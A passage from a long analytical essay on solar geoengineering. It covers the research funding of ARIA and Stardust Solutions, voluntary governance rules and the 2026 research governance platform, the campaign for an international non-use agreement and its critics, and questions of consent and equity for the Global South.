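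Only one of the five concerns the stratosphere. A Cambridge-led team plans to send up milligrams of mineral dust by balloon, expose it to the air there and bring it back without releasing any. The others are about brightening clouds or thickening Arctic sea ice. NERC's programme funds computer modelling and involves no outdoor work.

Public funders have no product to sell, so ARIA's critics instead object that it has committed public money to an idea that does not deserve it. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann compared the programme to treating cancer with aspirin. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how it chose its projects. ARIA must still answer requests under separate rules on environmental information, and it has received some. Its supporters say it has less reason than a company to want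 a favourable result, because the British government opposes deployment.

ARIA has also spent some of the money on studying how governments might misuse the science or quarrel over it. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026) reports that ARIA's smaller grants, of £10,000 to £500,000, are not open to commercial products.

In the United States, public money could serve a much less neutral purpose. George David Banks, who advised Donald Trump on international energy policy, urged Republicans in July 2026 to support federal research. He presented SAI as an "insurance policy" that would limit warming while allowing fossil fuel use to continue for a time. Research that Congress funded for this reason might be excellent, but it would confirm opponents' suspicions about mitigation deterrence.

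### Stardust's particle

Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman founded Stardust Solutions in 2023. All three are physicists with a background in Israel's nuclear establishment, and Waxman had been chief scientist of the country's Atomic Energy Commission, according to Marcus. Stardust, a Delaware company with headquarters near Tel Aviv, denies any affiliation with the Israeli government. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm, led Stardust's $60 million funding round, announced in October 2025. The Agnelli family's holding company, a major shareholder in Ferrari, also invested.

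Stardust is developing a reflective particle, equipment to spread it from aircraft and a system to monitor it. A solid particle could have advantages over sulphate, which heats the stratosphere and helps chlorine destroy ozone. Outsiders could not check whether Stardust's particle had these advantages, because for three years the company would not reveal what the particle was made of.

Talati criticized Stardust in December 2025, when the company was making strong claims without peer-reviewed research or outside oversight. It had promised papers for early 2026, but she noted that it had not always kept its promises to be transparent. Stardust planned to patent and license its particle, and had already begun lobbying the US government.

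Stardust published details of the particle on 14 May 2026. In *Can Some Very Tiny Particles Cool the Planet?*, a post to an online climate group about that day's *New York Times* report, Simmens (2026) noted that the company had released at least some of its proprietary information. Simmens took Keith's reaction in the report to be fairly positive, and recalled that Keith had been very sceptical before. A first reaction is weak evidence that the particle works, but other laboratories can now start to test the company's claims.

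The plans for outdoor tests are less clear. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the first could happen as early as April. Yedvab had told *Politico* that some tests would draw stratospheric air into an aircraft and expose the particles to it on board instead of releasing them. In May the company said it had not yet done any outdoor tests. Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, thought Stardust was moving much too fast and exaggerating what its technology could do.

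Stardust has largely written its own rules. In 2024 it hired Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, who advised it to be far more open. The company says governments should decide whether to deploy, and its staff have proposed starting tests with minuscule releases. These commitments are sensible, but nobody outside the company can enforce them except through ordinary aviation and environmental law, and a new owner could drop them.

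### A product that only governments could buy

Yedvab defended the company by telling Marcus that the worst outcome would be for governments to realise in ten years that they needed to reflect sunlight and find that nobody had finished the research. Private investors can pay for that work now, and they, rather than taxpayers, will lose the money if no government ever wants the result. Governments already rely on private companies for fighter aircraft and smallpox vaccine, which almost nobody else buys.

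Having only governments as customers also provides some safeguard, because Stardust would earn nothing by releasing particles that no government had ordered. Make Sunsets, by contrast, earns money by launching balloons and can sell cooling credits to anyone.

Stardust's investors can make a large profit only if at least one government buys from the company. That gives the company a reason to find its particle safe, to describe the climate as an emergency and to lobby for a programme. Evidence from medicine suggests that such motives affect research even without fraud. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

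If the company received a licence fee of 1 per cent on a programme costing $100 billion a year, it would collect $1 billion annually, about 13 times the total investors have put in so far.

The risk of termination shock would also make it very hard for a government to stop buying the particles, so a sole supplier could charge very high prices. Patents would be a smaller obstacle to switching suppliers than the need for new factories and manufacturing know-how. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so one filed in 2025 would expire in 2045, perhaps only a decade into a large programme. The US government can also use a patented invention without the owner's consent if it pays reasonable compensation. A government could protect itself by requiring a second supplier before starting deployment.

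Another danger is that Stardust might sell to a single state acting alone. Other countries would have less time to object if that state bought a finished system instead of developing its own, though the high price of manufactured particles limits this danger. To reassure those countries, a company could promise to sell only to a broad coalition, but it would give up its most eager customers.

Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law, a legal advocacy group, objects to the technology itself, which she calls "inherently unpredictable". The GeoFight, a group on the American right, is preparing a legal campaign against two companies, and has mixed its criticism of Stardust's technology with claims about chemtrails, the conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals. Better disclosure might satisfy MacMartin, but probably not Church or The GeoFight.

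### Principles without a policeman

Researchers have had plenty of written guidance, but very few of these rules include a way to stop a project. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) reviews the governance initiatives from 2006 to 2024 and rejects the common view that nobody governs the field, although it finds most of the activity in wealthy countries.

| Rules | Main requirements | Who can enforce them | Known to have stopped a project? |
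|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Principles, 2009 | Regulation as a public good; public participation; open results; independent assessment; governance before deployment | Nobody | No |
| US National Academies report, 2021 | Public register; code of conduct; review and permits for outdoor tests; conditions for ending research | Nobody, unless US agencies adopt them | No |
| American Geophysical Union framework, 2024 | Responsible research; climate justice; public participation; transparency; informed governance | Nobody | No |
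| ARIA's rules, 2025 | Small, reversible tests without toxic materials; environmental assessment and local consultation beforehand | ARIA, by withholding money | No public case |
| Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, announced 2026 | Charter; public disclosure; community engagement; scientific review | Nobody, because joining is voluntary | No |

Steve Rayner and four colleagues wrote the Oxford Principles for a British parliamentary inquiry. The principles allow private companies to take part, but call for governments to regulate geoengineering in the public interest and for researchers to publish their results openly. Such principles did not by themselves stop the company Stardust from keeping its particle secret for three years, and it still raised $75 million.

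A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended a federal research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years. The programme would allow outdoor releases only when researchers could not get the information from models or laboratories. *Solar Geoengineering Research Governance* (2021), the report's chapter on rules, treats who has a say in research as part of governance, alongside physical risk. The report also recommended "exit ramps", conditions agreed in advance under which the programme would end. The federal government never created the programme.

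Exit ramps would matter more if experiments got larger. POST describes small outdoor tests as releasing between a kilogram and a tonne of material, and intermediate ones up to 1,000 tonnes. By the Royal Society's estimates, 1,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would cool the planet by about a ten-thousandth of a degree. A rule based only on the effect on the climate would therefore permit tests thousands of times larger than any so far. In a 2026 preprint, Gregory Nemet finds a wide gap in scale between the experiments researchers have proposed and the deployments they model. Intermediate tests could fill that gap, but he argues they would need safeguards against escalation.

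The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a large scientific society, has a framework that covers research on both carbon removal and solar geoengineering. The framework's principles resemble the earlier ones, with more emphasis on justice. AGU publishes scientific journals, so it could in theory refuse papers from projects that ignored the framework. That possibility might worry a university researcher, but a company selling to governments could manage without the journals.

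ARIA's rules have more force because its researchers need its money. POST describes the arrangements as internal to ARIA, whereas Talati, a member of the oversight committee, calls it independent. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the members come from outside ARIA, but ARIA assembled the committee and decides what to fund. Talati also points out that the committee covers only ARIA's projects. The bodies that have held up experiments, SPICE's review panel and the SCoPEx advisory committee, were also tied to a particular funder or project.

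### The platform announced in February 2026

Talati's organisation, DSG, is trying to turn the principles into standard practice. On 24 February 2026 it announced the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform (SGRG) with AGU, the Natural Resources Defense Council (an American environmental group) and the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (an Indian research institute). In *The Case for a Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform*, written for SRM360, Michael Thompson of DSG argues that the multilateral system is in no position to produce rules, so institutions need to create shared ones themselves.

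The partners plan a charter that sets "red lines" for research, and a public website where projects disclose their methods, funders, conflicts of interest and plans for consultation. The website would keep earlier versions of these disclosures visible. The platform would also offer independent scientific review to projects that no agency examines, and might ask researchers to set money aside for possible damage. According to AGU (2026), the requirements would vary with the type of research, so a modelling study would face fewer than an outdoor test.

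All of this is voluntary. In *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform*, DSG stresses that the platform is not a regulator and cannot issue permits, but hopes to make "rushed, unaccountable research harder to do". A voluntary scheme probably could not do that alone, because careless researchers are the least likely to join. It could work indirectly if funders, journals or host institutions refused to deal with projects outside it.

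Some accounts make the platform sound more advanced than it was. E&E News' *Geoengineering gets a road map* described the February announcement as a launch, as did the ARIA-funded Cambridge centre that welcomed it (Centre for Climate Repair, *Geoengineering gets a road map*, 2026). The partners called February the start of joint development and planned the official launch for July. POST's briefing that month still called the platform "forthcoming", and whether it launched on schedule remains unconfirmed.

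No adopter has been confirmed either. In February, ARIA promised only to "work towards" becoming the first. If it does join, Talati will sit on the committee that oversees ARIA's research while leading one of the organisations that set the platform's standards. She has disclosed her role at ARIA, and few people know the subject as well, but the arrangement makes outside reviewers more important. An adopter with no ties to the founders would be better evidence that the rules have support.

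### Giving the rules some force

In *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice*, Francis and Lenzi (2026) suggest building on institutions that already oversee science. They argue that solar geoengineering research has more in common with other high-risk fields than with ordinary climate research, and should face similar oversight. University committees can already stop a study on human subjects or dangerous microbes, even if it is funded. Giving a committee the same power over outdoor geoengineering tests would not require a treaty, but it would cover companies only if a regulator or funder also required committee approval for private research.

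A government running its own programme would be even harder to control. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three ARIA-funded crisis simulations in which participants could not agree where research ended and deployment began. Those playing governments used the uncertainty to protect their own countries' experiments.

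## The campaign for non-use and its critics

Governments that cannot agree where research ends and deployment begins could avoid the question by stopping work before any outdoor test. *Solar geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they do this through an International Non-Use Agreement. Its 16 authors, led by Frank Biermann of Utrecht University, are mostly scholars of environmental politics and law. More than 60 senior academics launched a campaign for the agreement on 17 January 2022, the day the article appeared. By August 2026, more than 640 had signed, according to the campaign's website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement.

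### The five commitments

A country that joined would promise to:

1. stop its funding agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering technology, at home or through international bodies;
2. ban outdoor experiments in areas under its jurisdiction;
3. refuse patents on the technology, including supporting equipment such as aircraft converted to spray aerosols;
4. not deploy the technology, even if somebody else had developed it;
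5. object when international institutions treat planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in IPCC assessments.

General research on the climate and atmosphere would remain legal under the agreement. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign's open letter for academics to sign, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, allows exceptions, such as making surfaces more reflective locally. Biermann and his co-authors left open whether the agreement should be permanent or temporary, but the campaign's *This Initiative* now gives the goal as a global ban.

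The first commitment is hard to apply to computer modelling. Biermann and colleagues would identify forbidden work by its stated aim, for example in a grant proposal. A model of volcanic eruptions would be allowed, but a study of the best latitude for a fleet of tankers probably would not. NERC's programme, which models the effects of SAI without helping anyone to build it, could be allowed or forbidden. How much the agreement would reduce knowledge of SAI depends heavily on how forbidden work is defined.

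### Why SAI could not be governed fairly

The main argument for non-use concerns politics more than physical risk. Biermann and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Somebody would have to decide where to inject, how much to cool, for how long, and who pays for any harm.
2. These decisions would affect every country, and the poorest people would be the most exposed to mistakes. Fairness therefore requires real control by all countries, including a collective veto for the most vulnerable.
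3. The states able to develop SAI would not hand over that much control.
4. No existing institution could make them. The UN General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, and the Security Council cannot act against its five permanent members.
5. So nobody could govern SAI fairly in the present international system.

The third step is very plausible. The United States and China have rarely let poorer countries veto anything they considered strategically important. The second step is more open to challenge, because few global policies could meet its standard. Large emitters have also been warming the planet without the consent of poorer countries, and they will continue to if nobody uses SAI.

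Biermann and his co-authors accept that the global poor would be the first to suffer from drastic climate change, but reply that governments cannot achieve climate justice by addressing one injustice while committing another. This reply shows that SAI would be unfair, but not that it would be worse than the warming it masked. It also depends on the present state of international politics. The objection would weaken if institutions improved, so it supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one.

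A ban would require much less of those institutions than deployment would. Members would not have to set a dose or compensate anyone for a failed monsoon, and each could enforce the rules on its own territory. Critics are therefore only partly right that a world unable to govern SAI could not govern a ban either.

### Two failed resolutions

Governments have twice failed to agree on a text on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, which oversees the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and includes every UN member state. In 2019 a proposed resolution would have asked UNEP to assess geoengineering options. According to Biermann and colleagues, the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked it.

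Switzerland tried again in February 2024 with a draft that would have set up an expert group. *Examining the Rules, Risks, and Realities of Solar Geoengineering Governance* lists Guinea, Senegal, Monaco, Georgia and Israel among the first co-sponsors. African countries called for non-use during the talks, and other delegations would not accept that. Switzerland withdrew the draft when no consensus emerged.

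Neither draft would have banned or authorised anything. Their failure supports the campaign's claim that existing institutions could not manage SAI, but it also suggests that a treaty would be hard to agree. A coalition could still adopt one among its members, as Biermann and his co-authors suggest, without waiting for the countries that objected.

### Who has called for what

African governments have given non-use its strongest official support. In August 2023 the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment called for a global mechanism for the non-use of solar radiation management. The ministers repeated the call in July 2025 and urged African states to work towards a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. *RECENTI SVILUPPI DELLA GEOINGEGNERIA EVIDENZIANO I PERICOLI DELLA NORMALIZZAZIONE* (Church, 2026) also reports growing support among Pacific island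 states.

The European Parliament backed an international non-use agreement in November 2023. The German Environment Agency went further in April 2025 and recommended a binding ban on all solar geoengineering activities, including outdoor research. The agency was not neutral, since Dirk Messner, who wrote the 2022 article with 15 others, listed the agency as his affiliation, and one of its researchers sits on the campaign's coordinating group.

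The EU's national governments have taken a narrower position than the Parliament. On 21 April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment. Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)*, notes that the call does not extend to research. In 2024 the EU's scientific advisers had also recommended a moratorium on deployment while supporting responsible research.

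The moratorium was a small part of a document on energy and climate diplomacy. The Brussels Times' *EU ties energy threats to Ukraine war, pushes faster climate action* covers the ministers' decision without mentioning solar geoengineering. Council conclusions express a shared political position but do not bind member states as a law would. Church welcomed the call as reinforcing the 2010 biodiversity decision, but wants the EU to put the technology permanently off limits.

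Two other bodies called for moratoria that spring. In May the national science academies of the G7 countries advised against deployment and large field experiments in the Arctic until robust governance existed, but they did not extend this advice to the whole planet. In June the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, PARLATINO, asked its members' legislatures to limit or prohibit large experiments. It also wanted binding international rules to suspend deployment until there was conclusive evidence of safety.

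Britain published its official position on 29 September 2026. The government does not support deployment, has no plans to deploy, and supports responsible research that complies with domestic and international rules. POST had described the position in almost the same terms in July, so the statement formalised it without changing its substance.

### Non-use, a moratorium and "no plans"

These positions differ mainly on what to do about experiments. The table includes the Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent group of former political leaders that reported in 2023.

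| Position | Deployment | Large outdoor experiments | Small outdoor experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| PARLATINO | Suspended | Limited or banned | Not restricted |
| Climate Overshoot Commission | Suspended | Suspended if they risk significant harm across borders | Not restricted |
| G7 academies, for the Arctic only | Suspended | Suspended | Not restricted |
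| Council of the EU | Suspended | Not covered | Not covered |
| British government | Not planned | Existing law applies | Existing law applies |

Suppose a company asks a government for permission to release a tonne of reflective particles, and ten years later offers to sell that government a finished system. A member of the non-use agreement would have to refuse both. A government that followed the EU Council's position could permit the release but would have to refuse the system while the moratorium lasted. Britain could permit the release, and a later British government could buy the system without breaking any promise, because Britain has said it has no plans to use one but has not committed to refrain.

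A moratorium can also turn into a permanent ban, depending on the condition for lifting it. PARLATINO would keep its moratorium in place until there is conclusive evidence of safety. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist who helps coordinate the non-use campaign, told the University of Amsterdam that only full-scale deployment could show what SAI would do to the climate and to ecosystems. If he is right, no government could meet PARLATINO's condition without first breaking the moratorium. The G7 academies recommend waiting for better governance instead, which is a condition governments could meet.

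### The case for continuing research

Scientists who favour research answered the campaign with two open letters in February 2023. More than 140 signed a call for balance in research and assessment. More than 110, including the former NASA climate scientist James Hansen, signed a second letter supporting research on reflecting sunlight with aerosols. The second group stressed that supporting research did not mean supporting use. They expected governments to face a decision within a decade or two and wanted a thorough scientific assessment before then. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign called the second letter misguided in a reply listed on its blog the day the letter appeared.

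The number of signatures is weak evidence of which side is right. The campaign has had more than four years to collect names and accepts academics from any field, while scientists signed the letters at one point in time.

David Keith went further in September 2026, saying that researchers had had ample incentive for 25 years to find a fundamental problem with solar geoengineering and had found none (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). He judged its harms small compared with its benefits and thought the world needed trusted assessment of existing science much more than new science.

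His claim covers small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, so it offers little reassurance about a state that injects only in the north or a programme that keeps growing. Researchers with so little funding could also have missed some problems. But the fifth commitment would make it harder to provide the trusted assessment Keith requests. The IPCC is the body most governments trust to review climate science, and members of the agreement would object if its assessments treated SAI as an option. An IPCC report could still describe the risks, but it would be less useful to a government that wanted to compare them with the risks of going without SAI.

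Some critics, including the international lawyer Daniel Bodansky in 2025, oppose even a moratorium on deployment. In 2021, Bodansky and Andy Parker had argued that research was the best defence against moral hazard. Opponents of a moratorium argue that it would prevent nothing now, because nobody is ready to deploy. It could also be hard to end, since one pessimistic government could keep it in place if lifting it required consensus. And a ban on deployment could in practice extend to research, much as ETC Group read the 2010 biodiversity decision as a ban on every experiment.

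Supporters of a moratorium can reply that governments will find it easiest to agree before any of them has a programme to protect. That is a good reason to act early, provided governments also agree on who can lift the moratorium and on what evidence.

### Whether a ban would reach the free driver

The most common objection to a non-use agreement is that careful countries would join and dangerous ones would stay out. Those who proposed it acknowledge that it would bind only its members. The countries most likely to join early, in Africa and the Pacific, could not deploy SAI alone. The United States and China, which Horton, Smith and Keith consider the only states able to deploy SAI against strong opposition, have shown no sign of joining.

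The model of the unilateralist's curse can illustrate how a non-use agreement might affect the risk of mistaken deployment. If France, Germany and Brazil joined, seven capable states would remain outside the agreement instead of ten, though this is optimistic given Brazil's opposition in 2019. If deployment would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in states' estimates of its effects, the chance that at least one state deploys by mistake would fall from 82% to 70%. But if the loss of research made the remaining states' errors about 30% larger, the chance would return to roughly 82%.

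The campaign replies that an agreement would also change the behavior of countries outside it. Biermann and his co-authors expect a broad coalition to send a strong message to funding agencies, foundations and companies. If the European Union and the African Union both joined, their votes could help keep SAI out of climate agreements. Serious research groups, even those in countries that had not signed, would then find the subject unattractive.

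Suppose that, in the same model, such a stigma made the seven remaining states refuse to act unless they expected a benefit of at least half a standard deviation. The chance of a mistaken deployment would fall to 38%, or to about 60% if the states' errors were also 30% larger. Stigma would therefore prevent more mistaken deployments than the loss of knowledge caused, provided it influenced the capable states. It would also make them miss more beneficial deployments.

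Past bans give mixed evidence about whether a non-use agreement would restrain governments. Biermann and colleagues cite the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the moratorium on mining in Antarctica. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme. A full fleet for stratospheric aerosol injection would be much harder to hide. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a closer parallel to the proposed agreement, because the United States, Russia and China never joined. Legal trade in mines still nearly stopped. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Stigma seems able to restrain even countries outside a treaty until a government thinks its survival is at stake.

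The vulnerable free driver in Hartzmark and Shue's model is in that situation. A government expecting mass deaths from heat would probably care little about stigma, but it might need foreign help to build and operate a fleet, and its suppliers would have reputations to protect. The campaign could make better use of this dependence, since none of its five commitments would stop a company in a member country from selling engines to a deployer outside the agreement, or a member from lending that deployer an airfield. Because so few companies make large engines, export controls might restrain a free driver more than the ban on public research funding would.

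The patent rule could also backfire. Refusing patents would make the technology less profitable, but inventors must publish how an invention works to get a patent. Without patents, companies would have more reason to rely on secrecy, as Stardust did for three years.

### The campaign's answer on ignorance

Biermann rejects the idea that research prepares a fallback. In Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*, he predicts that such research will "simply delay and derail current global climate policies". The surveys and games on mitigation deterrence do not support such a confident prediction, though they provide little evidence about governments.

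A newer defence came in November 2026, just after the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without agreeing its main decision. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors identify four misconceptions in official assessments of solar geoengineering:

- that more research can solve problems that are not really gaps in knowledge;
- that precaution permits experiments instead of restraining them;
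- that calling for restrictions means silencing debate;
- that a say in how research is governed can replace the power to decide.

The first point is right about some disputes. Governments cannot decide by experiment whose monsoon to put at risk. But research could show how large the risk is, and governments might agree much more easily if it is small. The last point is a fair warning to projects that consult people after deciding to go ahead. At least three of the paper's authors, including Wewerinke-Singh, help coordinate the campaign, so the paper develops the campaign's case and does not independently confirm it.

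Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues also reject SAI as a way to manage overshoot. They argue that under the Paris Agreement, limiting warming to 1.5°C means following a path with little or no overshoot, so a world that passes that level by a wide margin has failed to meet the goal even if SAI masks the excess. This is a good answer to a government that wants to use SAI to claim it has met the goal, but it is much less useful to someone who expects to live through the overshoot and wants to know whether SAI would reduce the harm.

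### Delaying research because of catastrophic risk

People who study global catastrophic risks, events that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, have made a separate argument for delay. It does not assume that SAI will always be wrong:

1. No government is likely to have a good reason to deploy SAI for several decades.
2. Scientists and diplomats could prepare for deployment in less time than that.
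3. Research now might weaken emissions cuts and bring a dangerous technology within reach sooner.
4. So research should wait.

Some supporters of non-use fear dangers greater than a few bad harvests. Rival states might go to war over the climate, or a nuclear war or pandemic might stop a large programme and add a termination shock, the rapid warming that follows a sudden halt, to the original disaster. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which could destroy civilisation unless institutions become much stronger. On this view, the world loses little by holding off for a while on a technology that looks more dangerous than most.

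One objection to delay is that institutions rarely improve before people need them. Governments created the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, so waiting might achieve nothing. Supporters of delay reply that diplomats can do the necessary work later and still finish in time. They do not expect governance to improve by itself.

There is less time for research than there once seemed to be. POST reports that current emissions point to about 2°C of warming by 2050, the level at which Hartzmark and Shue assume a vulnerable country would act. Reflective's research plan would take ten years with coordinated funding and twenty without it. If designing and building a fleet took another ten years, research for a programme starting in 2050 would have to begin by 2030 with coordinated funding, and should have begun in 2020 without it. Delaying research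 makes more sense for someone who expects deep emissions cuts or thinks nobody should deploy until late in the century.

SAI might also reduce catastrophic risk. If the climate proved far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expect, even rapid emissions cuts might leave dangerous warming, and SAI could be the only way to lower the temperature quickly. Delay could then be very harmful, even if it would do no harm in most futures.

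Delay also works only if most of those able to do the research agree to it. If public funders stopped while Stardust continued, governments would have to get much of their information about the technology from a company that wanted to sell it to them.

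## Consent, the Global South and public opinion

The campaign for non-use and its critics both claim to be protecting the people most exposed to climate change. Most of those people live in poor countries and have had little say so far. Even if they had more say, it is unclear how many would have to agree before anyone could legitimately change the planet's temperature. A government acting alone might choose exactly the right amount of cooling and still have no legitimate right to impose it on everyone else.

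The usual demand is for consent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2015) discusses three models: explicit consent, which people actually give; implied consent, which others infer from what people do; and hypothetical consent, which people would give under suitable conditions. Wong notes that very few of the researchers who required consent had discussed the idea explicitly.

### Eight countries gain and two lose rain

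Suppose ten poor countries have equal populations, and a score out of 100 measures how well their people live. Without SAI, eight very hot countries score 30, and two farming countries that depend on the monsoon score 35. SAI raises the hot countries to 40 but weakens the monsoon, so the farming countries fall to 27.

The table adds two variations. In one, the farming countries are richer and fall from 45 to 37. In the other, they start at 35 as before, but each hot country gives up 2.5 points of its gain to compensate them, leaving the hot countries at 37.5 and the farming countries at 37.

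| Standard | Farming countries fall from 35 to 27 | Farming countries fall from 45 to 37 | Farming countries rise from 35 to 37 after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country consents | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Most countries consent | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The lowest score rises | Fails (30 to 27) | Passes (30 to 37) | Passes (30 to 37) |
| The procedure is fair | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure |

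The example is simplified but plausible. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* summarises a modelling study by Jie Jiang and colleagues in which SAI reduced extreme monsoon rain and raised the risk of drought in some regions, while neighbouring dry areas got more rain.

Unanimity protects the two farming countries from being sacrificed for the others, but it leaves eight countries in dangerous heat. Because the hot countries gain 80 points in total and the farming countries lose 16, the farming countries could also demand far more than their losses in return for their consent. A veto also makes warming the default, although the hot countries were never asked to consent to that either.

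*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that others can override a country's right to refuse SAI, particularly when major emitters refuse. This is a reasonable answer to a rich country that objects to SAI after doing much to cause the warming, but not to the two farming countries, which are poor and have presumably emitted little.

The other two kinds of consent are easier to obtain but worth less. A deployer could treat a country's silence as implicit consent, but silence is a poor sign of agreement when nobody can leave the atmosphere. Hypothetical consent depends on what a person would accept if they did not know which of the ten countries they would live in. That person would have an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 8, for an average gain of 6.4. Many people would accept that gamble, though a very cautious person would refuse because the worst possible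 score drops from 30 to 27. People in the farming countries can fairly object that they know where they live and never agreed to gamble.

Majority consent of states is more practical. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* describes a hypothetical coalition of poor countries that would start geoengineering only if rich countries broke their promises and most of its members approved. The essay calls the idea fanciful but uses it to challenge the assumption that everyone on Earth shares a common fate. In the example, such a coalition would vote eight to two for SAI, even if SAI left the two worse off than any country would have been without it. A three-quarters supermajority rule would give the same result.

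A government's consent may also not reflect the wishes of everyone it represents. A dictator could consent on behalf of people who would have refused, and a democratic majority could accept a drought that harmed a minority.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. The third standard in the table applies this principle to countries, which Rawls did not do. Unlike a vote, it takes into account how badly off people are. But it allows SAI to take 8 points from the richer farming countries without their consent, and a free driver could claim to meet it while acting alone.

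A fair procedure would at least give a hearing to those who stand to lose. Thompson (2026), of DSG, calls a decision legitimate when the people most affected have real power to shape it and others can see that they did. He argues that people will distrust a fair process they can't see, and that a process that only looks inclusive will cause a backlash. DSG's plans for research include public engagement aimed at strengthening legitimacy, "not creating vetoes". Withholding a veto is defensible for a small experiment, but if the same rule applied to deployment, the farming countries could take part in every meeting and still be unable to block a decision that reduced their rainfall.

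SAI meets all the substantive standards once the hot countries compensate the farming countries. Compensation therefore matters more in this example than the choice between unanimity and a majority. But the farming countries would have to trust the hot countries to keep paying for as long as SAI lasted, perhaps for centuries, and money might not replace a way of life that depended on the monsoon.

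### Most to gain, least control

The justice argument for SAI starts from the fact that rich countries caused most of the warming, while its worst effects fall on the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Irvine points out in *Landmark study shows the Global South is more supportive of SRM geoengineering* that richer countries have better housing, infrastructure and social security, and more disaster insurance. The same heatwave or flood therefore does more harm in a poor country. Rich countries might owe it to the people at risk to find out whether SAI could prevent some of that harm.

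The benefits might still be smaller than one would expect from the cooling alone. In simulations by Olumuyiwa Oloniyo and colleagues, also summarised in the May newsletter, SAI reduced dangerous heat in Africa but only partly lowered the overall risk from heat stress, because many people remained exposed and vulnerable.

Opponents reply that the people with most to gain do not decide what to study. An analysis by Sikina Jinnah of the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported in *This technology could alter the entire planet* (Temple, 2023), found that scientists in high-income countries had done about 80% of the research since 2009. China was the fourth most productive country, and Indian scientists had written dozens of papers. Jennie Stephens and Kevin Surprise argued in 2020 that the research relieves pressure on fossil fuels and so helps rich countries keep their economic power.

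Northern control of the research is a good reason to distrust its priorities but a weaker reason to stop it, because scientists in poor countries would have even less information about SAI if Northern funders stopped funding it. Jinnah also criticised academics and activists on both sides for pronouncing on the South's interests without involving people who live there.

African countries' interests in SAI differ. One study that Temple describes compared projected malaria risk in 2070 with and without SAI, assuming moderate emissions and a moderate dose. With SAI, the total risk of transmission was about the same, but millions fewer people were at risk in East Africa and 100 million more in West Africa. A single "African position" on SAI would have to cover people in both regions.

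### The Degrees Initiative

The Degrees Initiative funded the malaria study. It is a British non-profit that pays scientists in developing countries to study how SAI might affect their regions. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Royal Society and the World Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010 as a one-year project to write a report on research governance. It then began holding workshops in countries including India, China, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Andy Parker, who runs it and co-wrote the paper on the risk of termination shock, told Temple that workshops alone did not build expertise, so in 2018 the group started giving grants.

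By April 2023 Degrees had awarded nearly $2 million to researchers in 21 countries, in grants of up to $75,000. Topics included drought in South Africa, glaciers in Chile and the Indian monsoon. Each team works with established experts and uses data from existing climate models. Degrees does not fund outdoor experiments. Inés Camilloni's team in Buenos Aires studied the La Plata basin, which covers parts of five South American countries. The team found that SAI could make very low water and extreme temperatures less likely there but might increase flooding.

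Stephens objects that such funding inherently favours geoengineering. In her view, it builds a network of people with an interest in the subject and makes eventual use more likely. Parker called the idea that research inevitably leads to use "daft". He pointed out that interest in fertilising the ocean and making deserts more reflective faded after studies found these methods less effective or more dangerous than people had hoped.

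The results support Parker on one point, since an organisation that wanted only to promote SAI would have had little reason to fund a study in which 100 million more West Africans were at risk of malaria. Mohammed Mofizur Rahman, who worked on that study, opposes using SAI but thinks developing countries need to know who would be harmed. Stephens's worry about normalisation is harder to dismiss, because even unfavourable results can make SAI seem like an ordinary policy option.

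The small scale of the funding is another problem. The $2 million is less than 1% of what the world spent on solar geoengineering research between 2007 and 2025, although Degrees has continued to make grants since. The newspaper columnist on QOSHE, who writes from the Global South, welcomes Degrees' work but calls such efforts "dramatically under-resourced" and asks for research led by Southern institutions. Using existing model data keeps the projects cheap, but it means the teams mostly study deployments that other people designed. A government could set its own agenda instead. In 2026 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, set up a working group on the risks and governance of solar geoengineering in response to the country's extreme heat.

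### Free, prior and informed consent

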